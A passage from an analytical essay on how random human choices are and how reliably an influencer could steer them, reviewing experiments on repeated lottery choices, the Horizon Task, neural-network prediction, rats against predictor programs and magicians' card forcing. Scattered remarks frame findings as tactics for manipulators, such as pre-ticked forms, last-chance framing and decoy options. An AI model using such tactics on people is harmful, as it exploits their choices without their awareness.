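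Economists can often ignore the difference between these readings because both lead to the same formula. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) often uses "measurement noise" and "decision noise" interchangeably. But the difference matters a lot for manipulation, because a better instrument reduces measurement noise but not noise in the decision itself.

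Their results also show what more information about each person can reveal. They measured which of two gambles people prefer either by asking them to choose or by asking what amount would make the options equally good. When they looked only at the share of people favouring the safer gamble under each method, between 80% and 90% of experiments were consistent with stable preferences plus noise. When they linked each person's choices to that person's valuations, and assumed normally distributed noise and preferences, they rejected stable preferences in roughly 80% of 84 groups of data. The deviations followed a pattern. Between a sure amount and a lottery, people tended to be more cautious when choosing than when naming a value if the lottery had two outcomes, and less cautious if it had three. Some of what looked like noise in the totals was therefore an effect of how the experimenters asked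 the question, which an influencer can control.

A choice probability can hide a predictable pattern, as an example of Batley's shows. A person chooses among three options on five occasions. Two options have constant utilities of 2 and 3, while the third's utility runs 1, 4, 1, 4, 1. The person picks the third option on the second and fourth occasions, so Batley gives it a choice probability of 2/5, but a forecaster who had noticed the alternation would be right every time.

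McFadden's reading also need not cover all of the random term. *Dissecting the random component of utility* argues that differences between people are only one component of what analysts fail to observe, and that the size of the random part is unlikely to be constant across people, times or places. If that is right, an influencer can gain something just by finding out when a target's choices are less random.

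### Systematic error that looks like noise

A similar argument comes from neuroscience. Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012), in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong*, argue that researchers attribute too much of the variability in behaviour to random activity in the nervous system. They think that in complex tasks, more of the variability comes from the brain using an approximate method that is wrong in a consistent way.

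They explain this with a politician who gets an approval rating every week from two polling companies. Company A asks 900 people, company B asks 100, and true approval is always 60%. The best estimate gives A's figure a weight of 0.9 and B's 0.1, but a politician who doesn't know the sample sizes might average the two equally. By the usual sampling-error formula, the best estimate typically misses by about 1.5 percentage points and the equal average by about 2.6. The politician's estimate therefore varies more from week to week, although nothing random has happened in the politician's head. Anyone who saw both polls and knew the rule could predict the estimate exactly.

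Fixed mistakes seem at first to help a manipulator, because someone who learns the pattern of a target's mistakes and controls what the target sees can exploit them repeatedly.

The second example is less encouraging. Beck and colleagues simulated two units that judge which way a striped patch is tilted when every pixel of the image contains a little random noise. One unit used the best possible filter, and the other used a filter designed for stripes of a different width. Across 100 images with the same tilt, the second unit's response varied 54 times as much as the first's, so Beck and colleagues attribute more than 98% of its variability to the wrong filter. However, they also point out that neither unit would vary at all if the pixels had no noise. Predicting the second unit's response on a given occasion therefore requires knowing the pixel noise as well as the filter, and knowing it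 more precisely than for the first unit, because the wrong filter amplifies it.

So whether systematic error makes people predictable depends on where the amplified noise comes from. *Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off* distinguishes two causes of variable answers, intrinsic noise ("noise") and oversensitivity to particular observations ("variance"). An influencer who chooses the observations can exploit oversensitivity. But Beck and colleagues meant the pixel noise to stand for noise inside the observer, for instance in the light receptors of the eye, which someone designing a poster can't control.

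Their third simulation weakens one version of the noise view. A network of simulated neurons combined sight and sound to locate an object. Each neuron fired partly at random, but the randomness averaged out as the network grew, because the neurons' errors were independent. A network that gave too much weight to the less reliable sense stayed inaccurate at any size. If brains work like this, randomness in single neurons can't explain much erratic behaviour. But fluctuations that many neurons share, such as lapses of attention, don't average out. Four years later, Drugowitsch and colleagues attributed most errors of inference in their experiment to random imprecision rather than systematic bias.

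### What an influencer could do with better measurements

A manipulator who knows what causes a choice may still be unable to change it. Suppose a diner orders soup on cold days and salad on warm ones. The orders look like a coin flip to a waiter who doesn't know the temperature, but a waiter with a thermometer can predict every one. Knowing the temperature doesn't make the diner order soup on a warm day, though. It helps sell soup only if the waiter can respond to it, say by offering a discount on warm days, or can choose which days to push the soup. A con artist who needs a signature this afternoon can't wait for a better day, but may still be able to adjust the pitch.

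Measuring more therefore raises the prediction limit directly, but raises the control limit only to the extent that the influencer can use the information. The possible gain depends on how much of the variation has causes that someone could find. Two recent studies have tried to measure this with the same laboratory game.

### Playing the same game twice

In the Horizon Task, people play a series of short games with two slot machines. Each machine gives between 1 and 100 points per play, scattered around a hidden average, and one machine has the higher average. The experimenter dictates the first four plays of each game to control what the player knows about the machines. The player then has either one free choice or six. With only one, it makes sense to take the machine that looks better. With six, it can be worth trying the other machine first, because the player can use what they learn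 in later plays.

Researchers concentrate on the first free choice, when players in both conditions have the same information. Players with six choices ahead of them pick the worse-looking machine more often. Psychologists call this random exploration because they assume that people add some randomness to their choices, deliberately or automatically, when exploring is worthwhile.

Wang and Wilson tested the assumption by secretly repeating games. They analysed 65 students, after excluding 15 who did hardly better than chance. The students played about 154 games on average, including about 65 pairs in which they saw exactly the same four plays and payouts several minutes apart. The test works like the double-pass method, but with slot machines instead of grainy images. If nothing about a student's odd choices carried over from one game to its repeat, a student who picks the worse-looking machine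 with probability *p* should choose differently in the two games with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*).

The students' switching rate was lower than that, but far above zero. Wang and Wilson fitted a random utility model with two noise terms, one that stays the same when a game is repeated and one that is drawn afresh each time. The first term accounted for about 14% of the variance in random exploration (95% interval 5% to 29%), so they attributed up to 86% to randomness.

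Both figures are bounds, and the true share of deterministic causes could be a good deal higher. When Wang and Wilson tested their method on simulated players with known noise, it recovered only about 68% of the true size of the repeated term, which they call a slight underestimate. If the same bias affected the real data, the 14% would become roughly 26%. More importantly, as with any replay, the "random" share includes every cause outside the stimulus. Wang and Wilson's examples include where people look, whether they are fidgeting or scratching their nose, and what they remember of earlier games.

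A rough calculation indicates how much an influencer could gain by learning each share of the noise. If the noise follows a normal curve and an influence widens the value gap to one standard deviation of that noise, the influence succeeds 84% of the time. An influencer who learned the repeated 14% of the noise variance, and could adjust the push on each occasion to offset it, would succeed 86% of the time. One who instead learned and offset the other 86% would succeed 99.6% of the time. On these numbers, studying how a target reads the offer achieves little, and a large gain is possible only if the rest of the variation has causes that someone can measure in time.

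### More than a million plays and seven neural networks

Repeating a game reveals hidden causes in the game itself, but not how they work. Another approach is to give a very flexible model all the data and see whether it can predict the variation that counts as noise under a simple model. Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Random Exploration is Random*, using data from 1,392 people who had played 169,376 games of the Horizon Task, nearly 1.3 million individual plays. Wilson is also a co-author.

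The simple model was the logit formula with three adjustable numbers: a bonus for the less familiar machine, a bias towards the left or right, and the noise scale. Luo and colleagues compared it with seven kinds of neural network. The smallest was a recurrent network with two hidden units, and the larger ones included versions of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Luo and colleagues trained the networks on 80% of each person's games and scored them on held-back games.

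They measured fit with McFadden's *pseudo-R²*, which is 0 for a model that predicts the base rate for every choice and 1 for a model that gives probability 1 to every choice people make. The simple model scored 0.217, and the networks, whose inputs included the participant's identity, scored between 0.312 and 0.385. These scores mean that the probability given to the choice a person went on to make was, as a geometric average, 0.50 for the base rate, 0.58 for the simple model and 0.65 for the best network.

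The simple model had therefore treated some structure as noise. Luo and colleagues wanted to know whether hidden patterns also explained the extra variability when people have six choices ahead of them. If so, the networks should have improved more on those games than on the others, and the difference in predictability should have shrunk. The table gives the percentage of first free choices that the models predicted correctly, averaged across the networks.

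| What the models were given | Simple model, one free choice | Simple model, six | Networks, one free choice | Networks, six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's games pooled | 80.7 | 73.2 | 81.1 | 73.1 |
| The identity of the player | 79.9 | 73.7 | 81.9 | 75.9 |
| Only each person's first game | 88.1 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 75.3 |
| Earlier games as well as the current one | – | – | 78.4 | 73.0 |

Choices were harder to predict in every row when players had six free choices to come than when they had one. In the second row, which is the fairest comparison, the networks beat the simple model by 2.0 points with one free choice to come and by 2.2 points with six, so the difference between the conditions hardly changed. Without information about who was playing, the networks did no better than a model with three adjustable numbers. The networks got few extra choices right, so much of the improvement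 in pseudo-R² must have come from better-calibrated probabilities.

The difference narrowed in the first-game analysis because the networks lost more accuracy on the easier games. Luo and colleagues suggest that the networks recovered some structure there, but this is hard to accept because the networks were less accurate than the simple model in both conditions. One game per person is probably too little data for a neural network.

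Two of the other tests were weaker than they look. The networks that used earlier games received only the four dictated plays from each, not the player's free choices, which an influencer would probably want to know first. In another analysis, Luo and colleagues predicted all six free choices in a game. Accuracy generally rose towards the end, as expected if people explore less when little time remains, but it never reached the level of the games with one free choice. However, the network had only the dictated plays and its own earlier guesses, while the players had seen the rewards from their free choices. At least some of the remaining "randomness" in those late choices may therefore come from information that the players had and the network lacked.

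The paper's title is stronger than its conclusion. In the discussion, Luo and colleagues say that the remaining difference "does not by itself establish irreducible stochasticity". They explain that a flexible model can find only patterns in the recorded data, and nobody recorded where participants were looking, how they moved, or how attentive, aroused or bored they were. They suggest tracking eyes, movements, pupils and heart rates in future studies. The study is also narrower than its title suggests. It examines why people are less predictable with six choices ahead than with one, and doesn't estimate how much of human choice is random overall.

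In the study, networks of very different designs and sizes reached similar accuracy, so a cleverer model of the same records is unlikely to do much better. The remaining error comes either from chance or from something outside the records. People followed the payouts more closely when they had a single choice left. Wang and Wilson found that both of their noise terms grew in the same proportion when people had six choices left, and they suggest that people may give less weight to the rewards they have seen. A seller with the better-looking offer might therefore get a more dependable answer by presenting it as the last chance to choose.

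### Scoring a model of a person against that person

Researchers who build models of particular individuals often judge them against how often people agree with themselves. A simulation's *raw accuracy* is the share of a person's answers that it matches. This was 72.8% for Park and colleagues' simulations, or 75.2% after further training. Dividing these figures by the participants' self-agreement rate of 79.5% gives *normalised accuracies* of 92% and 95%. A normalised accuracy of 100% means that the simulation matches a person's answers as often as the person does.

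Normalising is a sensible way to compare surveys, because no one should expect a model to score highly on questions that people answer almost at random. But a model's normalised score can exceed 100%, because a forecaster who knows people's favourites can be right more often than people agree with themselves. For a question with two options, let *m* be the probability that a person picks their favoured option. A forecaster who always predicts that option is right with probability *m*. If the person's two answers are independent, the probability that they match is lower than *m* by (2*m* − 1)(1 − *m*). This gap is zero if the person always gives the same answer or is evenly split, and is largest, at 12.5 percentage points, when *m* is 0.75.

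Luo and colleagues report only raw accuracy for the Horizon Task. If every player chose their favoured machine 76% of the time when they had six choices ahead, they would make the same choice in two identical games only about 64% of the time, and a network that was right 76% of the time would have a normalised accuracy of about 120%.

The same raw score can thus look excellent or merely good, depending on the prediction limit. Park and colleagues' simulations matched 72.8% of the answers, which is 92% of the limit if the limit is 79.5%. If the limit is 88.4%, which is also compatible with the participants' self-agreement under simple assumptions, the simulations reached 82% of it. Random guessing would have matched 35% of the answers. The simulations covered 85% of the distance from guessing to self-agreement, and 90% after the further training.

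All of these standards assume a forecaster who knows the person and the question, but not the circumstances of the particular occasion, such as whether the person slept badly or had just read an alarming headline. On the unmeasured-causes view, a model that also had this information could do better than *m*, and no amount of self-agreement data would show that in advance. Timing matters for the same reason. If researchers interview someone and score the model on a survey from the same day, the interview and the survey answers both reflect that day's mood, but the person's answers two weeks later don't. The model could then match people better than they match themselves without capturing anything lasting about them.

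### Why the leftover can't be proved random

Suppose a person picks A with probability 0.6. We would see the same frequencies if a number, spread evenly between 0 and 1 and fixed before each choice, determined what the person picked. They would pick A whenever the number was below 0.6, so every choice would have a definite cause. We can construct such a number for any set of choice probabilities, so records of choices can't show whether it stands for something real, such as the person's level of arousal, or is just a way of writing down chance.

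Further measurements can support this view but can't rule it out. If researchers record arousal and predictions improve, part of the variation had a measurable cause, but if predictions don't improve, the cause may be something they didn't record. Similarly, the numbers from a pseudo-random generator can pass statistical tests for randomness, even though anyone who knows the program and its starting value can calculate them all.

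One weakness of the unmeasured-causes view is that this makes it impossible to refute. Saying that some unknown cause explains the rest predicts nothing until someone identifies the cause. So far, searches for such causes in repeated gambling choices have found little. The order of questions explained nothing in Spicer and colleagues' experiments, and Luo and colleagues' networks gained only about two points of accuracy. An influencer who used the kind of extra information these researchers had would do only slightly better than one who used a simple formula.

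Even if every choice has a cause, we may be unable to measure it. Beck and colleagues list chaotic behaviour in networks with balanced excitation and inhibition as one possible source of neural variability. A chaotic system follows fixed rules, but tiny differences in its starting state grow until they change the outcome. Predicting it for long would require measuring its state far more precisely than anyone can measure a living brain.

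Timing sets another limit. If the decisive cause arises half a second before the choice, an influencer has to detect it and respond within that half second. A salesman across the table can watch the customer's face and change the pitch mid-sentence. But the sender of a letter has to settle the wording days in advance, so whatever happens to the reader in the meantime is effectively chance to the sender.

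## The view that people waver only when the options are close

Mosteller and Nogee's subject wavered over middling prizes but took the bet every time when the prize was high enough. Somebody who wanted him to take it only had to raise the prize, whether noise in his brain or some unrecorded cause made him waver. On this view, people waver when the value gap between options is small and stop when it is large, so wavering limits an influence only until the influence widens the gap. A choice can matter a great deal even when the gap is small, as when someone is torn between two job offers.

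Some economists agree that people change their answers mostly when the options are close, but think people do this on purpose. Someone who varies their answers on purpose could vary them more when another person tries to manipulate them.

### The same question three times in a row

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked 80 undergraduates in Los Angeles to choose between lotteries. Each lottery paid tokens, worth a dollar per 20, depending on the roll of a four-sided die. The experimenters paid each student for only one choice, picked at random, so nobody could reduce their risk by collecting from both lotteries in a pair.

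There were ten pairs of lotteries. In three of them one lottery dominated the other, as with 103 tokens for certain against 98 for certain. In three "easy" pairs neither lottery dominated but one was clearly better, as with 100 tokens for certain against a lottery that paid 20 on three faces of the die and 101 on the fourth. In the four "hard" pairs neither lottery was clearly better, as with an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens against a lottery that paid 32, 45, 45 or 56 depending on the roll.

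The students saw each pair three times, spaced far apart, with no warning that it would repeat. They also saw each pair once with the extra option of paying one token (five cents) to let a computerised coin toss decide. Later they answered seven of the ten questions three times in a row, and the instructions warned them about the repeats.

When the repeats were far apart, 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one question, and 71% still did when the repeats came in a row. Nearly all the changes were on hard pairs. With distant repeats, between 39% and 51% of students changed their answer on each hard pair, compared with 0% to 6% on each of the others. 29% of the students paid for the coin toss at least once.

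The 90% figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because each student had ten questions on which to be inconsistent. A reanalysis by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that students gave the same answer all three times in more than 78% of cases. If every student had the same choice probability for a given pair, even the highest rate of change, 51%, would mean that they picked their favoured lottery about 78% of the time.

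### Why someone might vary on purpose

Agranov and Ortoleva sort explanations of why people change their answers into three classes. In random utility models, a person's tastes shift between occasions, and the person picks whatever suits them at the time. In models of bounded rationality, which include the drift-diffusion model, tastes are stable but the person sometimes fails to pick the better option. In models of deliberate randomisation, the person varies their answers because they want a mixture of the options.

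Someone who maximises expected utility never strictly prefers a mixture of two lotteries, because a coin toss between them can't be worth more than the better one. But a person who is unsure of their own tastes, and judges every lottery by the least favourable of them, can prefer a mixture. Suppose that lottery A is worth $10 and B is worth $6 by one set of tastes, and the values are reversed by another. Either lottery alone is then worth $6 in the worst case. A coin toss between them is worth more than $6 by both sets of tastes, so the person prefers it to either lottery. This is the idea behind the model of cautious choice, by Cerreia-Vioglio and others, that Agranov and Ortoleva use to represent the whole class.

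Agranov and Ortoleva tell the classes apart by assuming that tastes don't shift between a question and its immediate repeat, and that someone who knows the question is the same gathers no new evidence about it. Under these assumptions, shifting tastes and mistakes can make people change their answers only when the repeats are far apart. This pattern fitted 23% of the students. Another 61% changed their answers both when the repeats were far apart and when they were immediate, which only deliberate randomisation can explain, and 6% never changed an answer. Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that a desire to randomise was the main cause of the changes.

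Two other observations support the same conclusion. When a hard question came up three times in a row, the median student took 7 seconds over the first answer but only 2 seconds over each of the others, about as long as it takes to move a mouse. The students seem to have planned all three answers at the start. And when a questionnaire asked students why they had changed their answers to consecutive repeats of a question, 79% gave a deliberate reason, and most of them mentioned hedging or diversification. One student wrote that "some options were not clearly better, would give each a try".

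Much of this rests on the assumption that a person's random term stays the same when a question is immediately repeated. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their data don't rule out a random utility model in which each consecutive question gets a fresh random term. The assumption is also doubtful if people value a lottery by recalling past experiences, since they could recall different ones two seconds later. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues add that people may answer a repeated question faster because they have already read it. They also suspect that warning students about repeats leads them to think the experimenters expect varied answers. The questionnaire has a weakness too, since people are good at inventing reasons for what they have already done.

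Agranov and Ortoleva also ran three short experiments in which people answered one question three times in a row. Of 47 students who chose between payments now and payments in two weeks, 34% changed their answer. Of 57 who chose how to divide money between themselves and two others, 42% did. Wavering therefore isn't limited to gambling.

The remaining short experiment fits poorly with the simplest version of the value-gap explanation. In it, 26 students at the California Institute of Technology were given one of the hard pairs at ten times the original stakes, and 13 of them (50%) changed their answer. At the original stakes, 45% changed their answer to the same pair, also asked in a row. If the noise scale were fixed, making every payoff ten times larger would also make the gap about ten times larger, and most of the wavering should have stopped. The sample was small and came from a different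 university, but the result suggests that noise grows when the stakes of both options grow together. If so, an influencer would gain little by making a decision feel momentous and would have to favour one option instead.

### Pairs that are neither easy nor hard

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues object that the Los Angeles experiment couldn't separate the difficulty of a question from the gap in value between its options. The average payoffs of the two lotteries differed by 0 to 7.25 tokens in the hard pairs and by 15 to about 60 tokens in the easy ones. Agranov and Ortoleva had reported that differences in expected utility explained little about who wavered once they controlled for the hard and easy labels. But if the labels mean "close" and "far apart", controlling for them already accounts for the effect of the gap. This is likely, because the easy pairs were those on which most people in a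 pilot study quickly agreed, and people agree more and answer faster when the gap is wide.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 103 students in Zurich, using seven of the original lottery pairs and 30 new ones, mostly of intermediate difficulty. Each student faced every pair four times, with the repetitions spaced far apart. In a separate task, the students could choose to randomize. For each pair they picked one of five urns, each holding four balls marked A or B in different proportions, and a ball drawn from the urn would decide which lottery they got.

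The table gives the percentage of cases in which people changed their answer at least once, or chose an urn with both kinds of ball. The Los Angeles figures are ranges across the pairs of each type. Zurich students had four chances to be inconsistent instead of three, which raises their rates slightly.

| Type of pair | Los Angeles, repeats far apart | Los Angeles, repeats in a row | Zurich, repeats far apart | Zurich, mixed urn |
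|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lottery dominated the other | 0–6 | 0 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| Easy | 0–3 | 1–6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| New pairs | – | – | 16.2 | 23.9 |
| Hard | 39–51 | 33–48 | 50.5 | 49.3 |

The new pairs fall between the easy and the hard ones, as expected if consistency rises with the value gap. But if researchers infer the gap from how consistently people choose, then "people waver only when the gap is small" is true by definition. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues avoided this circularity by estimating each student's attitude to risk from 20 pairs and using it to calculate the gaps in 37 others. Students did answer more consistently on pairs with wider estimated gaps, with a correlation of 0.71 across pairs.

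For one person facing one pair, however, the estimated gap between the options accounted for only about 5% of the variation in consistency. The true link is probably stronger, because twenty choices give only a rough estimate of someone's tastes. Still, an influencer who knew a target no better than this could tell which questions people generally waver on, but could say little about whether the target would waver.

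The urn choices were a direct test of the claim that people change their answers in order to mix. Someone who wanted one chance in four of getting A should pick the urn with one A ball and also choose A in one of their four repeated answers. Students picked a mixed urn in 945 cases, and their repeated answers matched its proportions in only 15.24% of them. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reject the hypothesis that students mixed in the same way in their urn choices and their repeated answers.

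Even a student who drew every answer at random from the chosen urn would match its proportions exactly only about 40% of the time. The actual rate of 15% was far lower, and in 61% of the 945 cases the student had picked the same lottery all four times. So the students who said they wanted a mixture had mostly not been producing one. They were not warned that the choices would repeat, so the result concerns the kind of inconsistency that most studies of repeated choice measure. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people like to mix when offered the chance.

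### How often people pay for a coin toss

Their other two experiments offered a coin toss instead of urns. In the one with halved payoffs, 225 online participants chose a free coin toss 4.66% of the time at full payoffs and 5.48% of the time at half payoffs. The increase is statistically clear but very small, given that the gap between the options was halved. This again fits noise that scales with the stakes, although it may also just mean that few people like coin tosses.

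In the other experiment, 221 online participants faced seven of the original pairs eight times each. Four times they chose between the two lotteries alone, and four times they could also choose a coin toss that was free or cost 10p, 30p or 50p. They took the coin 11.89% of the time when it was free and about 4.5% when it cost money, and 165 of the 221 never paid for it.

That leaves 56 people, or 25%, who paid at least once. In Los Angeles the figure was 29%. Agranov and Ortoleva counted people who ever paid for a coin toss, while Alós-Ferrer and colleagues emphasise how rarely people paid, but the behaviour in the two experiments looks much the same, with about a quarter of people sometimes paying to leave a choice to chance. They do it far too rarely to account for their changing answers, since participants in the online experiment were inconsistent in 32% of cases when no coin was on offer.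 Most of those who noticed the repeats said they had tried to be consistent. Of the 31 who said they hadn't, ten mentioned hedging.

One result in this experiment goes against the value-gap explanation, since the estimated gap did not significantly predict who would choose the coin. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues attribute this to the small set of pairs, which again left out the intermediate ones.

### Small gaps that nobody wavers over

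The dominated pairs show that people can choose consistently even when the payoffs are close. In the choice between 103 and 98 tokens, the gap was smaller than in three of the four hard pairs, yet 99 of the 103 Zurich students gave the same answer all four times.

A random utility model that adds separate noise to the value of each option can't easily explain this, because it implies that people waver whenever the gap in value is small. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point to models that place the randomness in a person's tastes instead, such as how much they dislike risk that day. Anyone who likes money prefers 103 tokens to 98 whatever their attitude to risk, so a shift in that attitude can't reverse the choice.

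An influencer can therefore secure a reliable choice more cheaply by offering the target option beside a slightly worse version of it than by paying a large bribe, as long as no rival like the pony in Savage's example is also available.

### Whether people want the mixtures they make

Two more recent experiments reached different conclusions about whether people vary their choices on purpose. In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) gave 109 students in Rome a different set of lottery pairs, with each pair appearing first four times in shuffled order and then three times in a row. The switching rate was 34.3% on easy pairs and 38.4% on hard pairs when the order was shuffled, and 20.4% and 27.1% when the repetitions were consecutive. They attribute the drop to inattention or poor memory, and most of the remaining switching to strategy.

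In their account, people waver because attention-grabbing features conflict. One lottery offers a better chance of the top prize but also a greater risk of getting nothing, and a person who can't decide which matters more occasionally takes the high-stakes option to try it. Switching was much more common in pairs with this kind of conflict, especially when the student had just picked the lottery with the better chance of the top prize. Whether a pair was labeled easy or hard made no significant difference.

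That last result is less surprising than it seems, because in the easy pairs in Rome neither lottery was much better than the other. In one pair, a 37.5% chance of 10 against a 12.5% chance of 30, the average payoffs were the same. When Manghi and colleagues included conflict in their statistical model, switching fell as the difference in average payoffs grew. In their formula, too, people mix when the overall margin between the lotteries is small. So they agree with Alós-Ferrer and colleagues about when people waver, and their data on switching can't show whether the students switched on purpose.

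In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney (2026) tested the motive more directly, with 900 online participants in three groups. The main group used a slider to build their preferred mixture of two lotteries, say 70% A and 30% B. Later they could mix A with the mixture they had built. Anyone who built the mixture because it was the best option available should now choose it alone, but anyone who chose 70% only to express a leaning towards A should lean towards A again, because the mixture is partly made of B.

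Among people who had built a real mixture, about 15% of the second answers fitted a true preference for that mixture, and about 76% fitted a leaning toward one option with some noise. The figures were 11% and 78% in a group that made ten choices in a row instead of using a slider. Adeney concludes that mixing is mostly not deliberate.

The 76% should be compared with what chance would produce, because the noise explanation allows a much wider range of answers than a preference for mixtures does. People who set the slider at random would fit the noise pattern about 60% of the time, or 69% if their first answers were distributed like the real ones. They would fit a preference for mixtures 18% of the time. In these two groups, fewer people kept their mixture than chance would produce, which is strong evidence against a preference for mixtures. The evidence for noise is weaker. When Adeney told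 a third group that one of the lotteries on the screen was the one they had preferred earlier, the share that fitted a preference for mixtures rose to 24%, above the 18% expected by chance, so some people may want their mixtures but fail to recognise them.

It is also a little odd to call a slider setting noise, because moving a slider to 70% is a single deliberate act and may just be how people say that they like A somewhat better. Agranov and Ortoleva make a weaker claim in their survey of the field, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (2022), than in their experiment. They write that preferences do vary and people do make mistakes, and that the desire to randomise is an additional cause of randomness in choice.

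### Becoming unpredictable against an opponent

None of the lottery experiments gave anyone a reason to be unpredictable, but games against an opponent do. In *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (2014), Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues had rats choose between a left and a right port while a computer program tried to predict each choice from the rat's earlier ones. The rat could get a reward only by choosing the port the program hadn't predicted, so a rat that chose at random would be rewarded half the time.

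The researchers used three programs of increasing strength. The weakest acted on a rat's bias only when it was pronounced, the middle one acted on any bias, and the strongest used a machine-learning method that combines many faint regularities into one good prediction. Against the weakest program, the rats earned a reward on 41.6% of trials in their first session and kept some visible patterns. A few rats later reached 60%, which is more than random choice can earn, so they must have learned to outguess the program.

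The same sequences of choices would have earned only 30.6% against the strongest program. But the rats that actually faced that program earned about as much as those facing the weakest one, because their choices had become less patterned and so harder to predict.

Tervo and colleagues then changed the rules so that one sequence, such as left-left-right, always earned a reward. Rats that had played against the middle program learned this, and by the third session they earned a reward on about 24% of trials. Repeating the sequence perfectly would have earned one on 33%. Rats that had played against the strongest program earned a reward on 14.5% of trials, no better than random choice, and had apparently stopped learning from rewards. When the researchers suppressed a particular input to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in modelling the environment, rats began to respond to feedback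 again. So the brain could switch the randomness on and off, and it was not just a failure to choose well.

A manipulator who rewarded the behaviour they wanted would have lost control of these rats, at least for three sessions. The rats missed an easy reward as a result.

People do something similar but less extreme. In *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure* (Kikumoto and Mayr, 2019), people played a game in which a fox wins by matching a rabbit's choice and the rabbit wins by choosing differently. Some simulated opponents switched between the two choices often and others seldom. After winning a round, players adjusted their own switching to the opponent's habits. After losing, they switched about half the time, almost regardless of the opponent. Giving them longer to think between rounds didn't change this, so the cause was probably not just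 confusion after losing.

In this game, losing made players unpredictable. A con artist's victim usually believes they are winning until the money is gone, so they wouldn't get that signal.

### What each explanation means for an influencer

If people waver because the options are close, an influencer can end the wavering by making one option clearly better. Agranov and Ortoleva found that people choosing between a sure amount and an even chance of $20 or nothing wanted to mix the two, on average, for every sure amount between $5.30 and $12. That range is wide for a lottery worth $10 on average, and a fifty-cent change near the middle would do little to stop the wavering. But an influencer who wants people to choose the sure amount can offer $13, and the average person stops wavering. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues interpret such ranges as imprecise preferences instead of a desire to mix, but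 the influencer's remedy is the same.

Hedging is a different obstacle because it requires several answers. A person who plans to try each lottery and has just chosen A twice is likely to choose B next, so the third answer is easier to predict than if each answer were an independent draw. The influencer can also ask only once, in which case the person can hedge only by tossing a mental coin.

Explicit coin tosses may even help an influencer. Agranov and Ortoleva describe a field experiment by the economist Steven Levitt in which people facing difficult decisions could flip a coin, and tended to follow the result. Whoever controls the coin therefore has some control over the decision. People close to indifference are the most open to this influence, even though their wavering was supposed to protect them from manipulation.

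Only variation against an opponent responds to the influencer. It doesn't disappear when the influencer gets better at prediction, and in the rats it increased. But the larger the gap between the options, the more the target loses by choosing at random. In the rats' game against the predictor, neither port was better in itself, so they lost nothing by it. A person who decides at random whether to take a large bribe gives up half of it on average. To stay unpredictable, the target has to care enough about resisting to keep accepting such losses.

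## How reliable a single influence can be

People who don't know that someone is trying to influence them have no reason to be unpredictable on purpose. An influence can still fail because of ordinary noise, or because a person sometimes chooses without looking at the options. How often it fails also depends on how strong an influence the influencer can exert.

### The control limit as a formula

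Suppose a person chooses between a target option and a single rival. Lapses, in which they ignore the options, split evenly between the two and so add half the lapse rate to the probability that they choose the target. The rest of the time they follow the logit formula, so the influencer does best to make the value gap in the target's favour as wide as possible. If G is the widest gap the influencer can create, the control limit is

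P_max = lapse/2 + (1 − lapse) × 1 / (1 + exp(−G/scale))

With a lapse rate of 4%, an influencer succeeds at most 62% of the time if they can widen the gap to half the noise scale (0.02 + 0.96 × 0.622), and at most 93% if they can widen it to three noise scales (0.02 + 0.96 × 0.953). The table gives the control limit, in per cent, for other values.

| Lapse rate | G = 0.5 noise scales | G = 1 | G = 3 | G = 5 | G unlimited |
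|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62 | 73 | 95 | 99.3 | 100 |
| 4% | 62 | 72 | 93 | 97 | 98 |
| 10% | 61 | 71 | 91 | 94 | 95 |

Noise causes nearly all the failures when the gap G is small, but only lapses are left when G is very large. Noise therefore limits the reliability of an influence only if something stops G from growing. Otherwise, the lapse rate alone sets the limit.

Even the lapse rate limits control only if the influencer can't decide what happens when people aren't paying attention. If a form has the target option already ticked, every lapse produces the choice the influencer wants. With a 4% lapse rate and a gap of three noise scales, this raises the control limit from 93% to 95%. With an unlimited gap, the limit rises to 100%.

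### What keeps the gap from growing

G is the gap after the influence has acted, so it includes the person's prior preference. Suppose an influencer can add five noise scales to the value of the target. With the same 4% lapse rate, someone who was indifferent will then choose the target 97% of the time. Someone who preferred the rival by four noise scales will choose the target 72% of the time, and someone who preferred the rival by six will choose it 28% of the time. The same influence can therefore be almost certain to work on one person and likely to fail on another, even though their choices are equally noisy.

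To be reliable, a push has to be large compared with the noise in a person's choices, and that noise seems to grow with the stakes. If the noise scale is £2 when someone chooses between two shirts, a £6 discount creates a gap of three noise scales. If it is £500 when they choose between two cars, the same gap requires a £1,500 discount.

Rules also limit G. A doctor may recommend a treatment but is not allowed to pay the patient to accept it, and a car dealer must not lie about the mileage. But swindlers ignore such rules, so the rules limit only the influencers who obey them.

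Pushing harder can backfire. In *A Psychologically Based Taxonomy of Magicians' Forcing Techniques*, Pailhès, Rensink and Kuhn describe a trick that uses reverse psychology to steer people towards one of five cards. When the performer used simple reverse-psychology instructions, 41% of people took the target card. With the traditional script, which is supposed to make people suspicious of the other cards, only 13% did, below the 20% expected by chance.

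### Picking a card

In a technique called forcing, a magician covertly steers a spectator towards a particular item while the spectator feels free to choose. Psychologists have measured how often some forcing techniques work, so forcing is a convenient test of how reliable a single influence can be.

*Influencing choice without awareness* (Olson, Amlani and colleagues, 2015) reports the most successful of these experiments. A professional magician approached people on university campuses and the streets of Vancouver. He flipped through a deck of cards in about half a second and asked each person to choose one by looking at it. One card stayed in view longer than the others. Of the 105 people whose trials the researchers analysed, 103 (98%) chose that card, and only ten of those 103 said they had not felt free.

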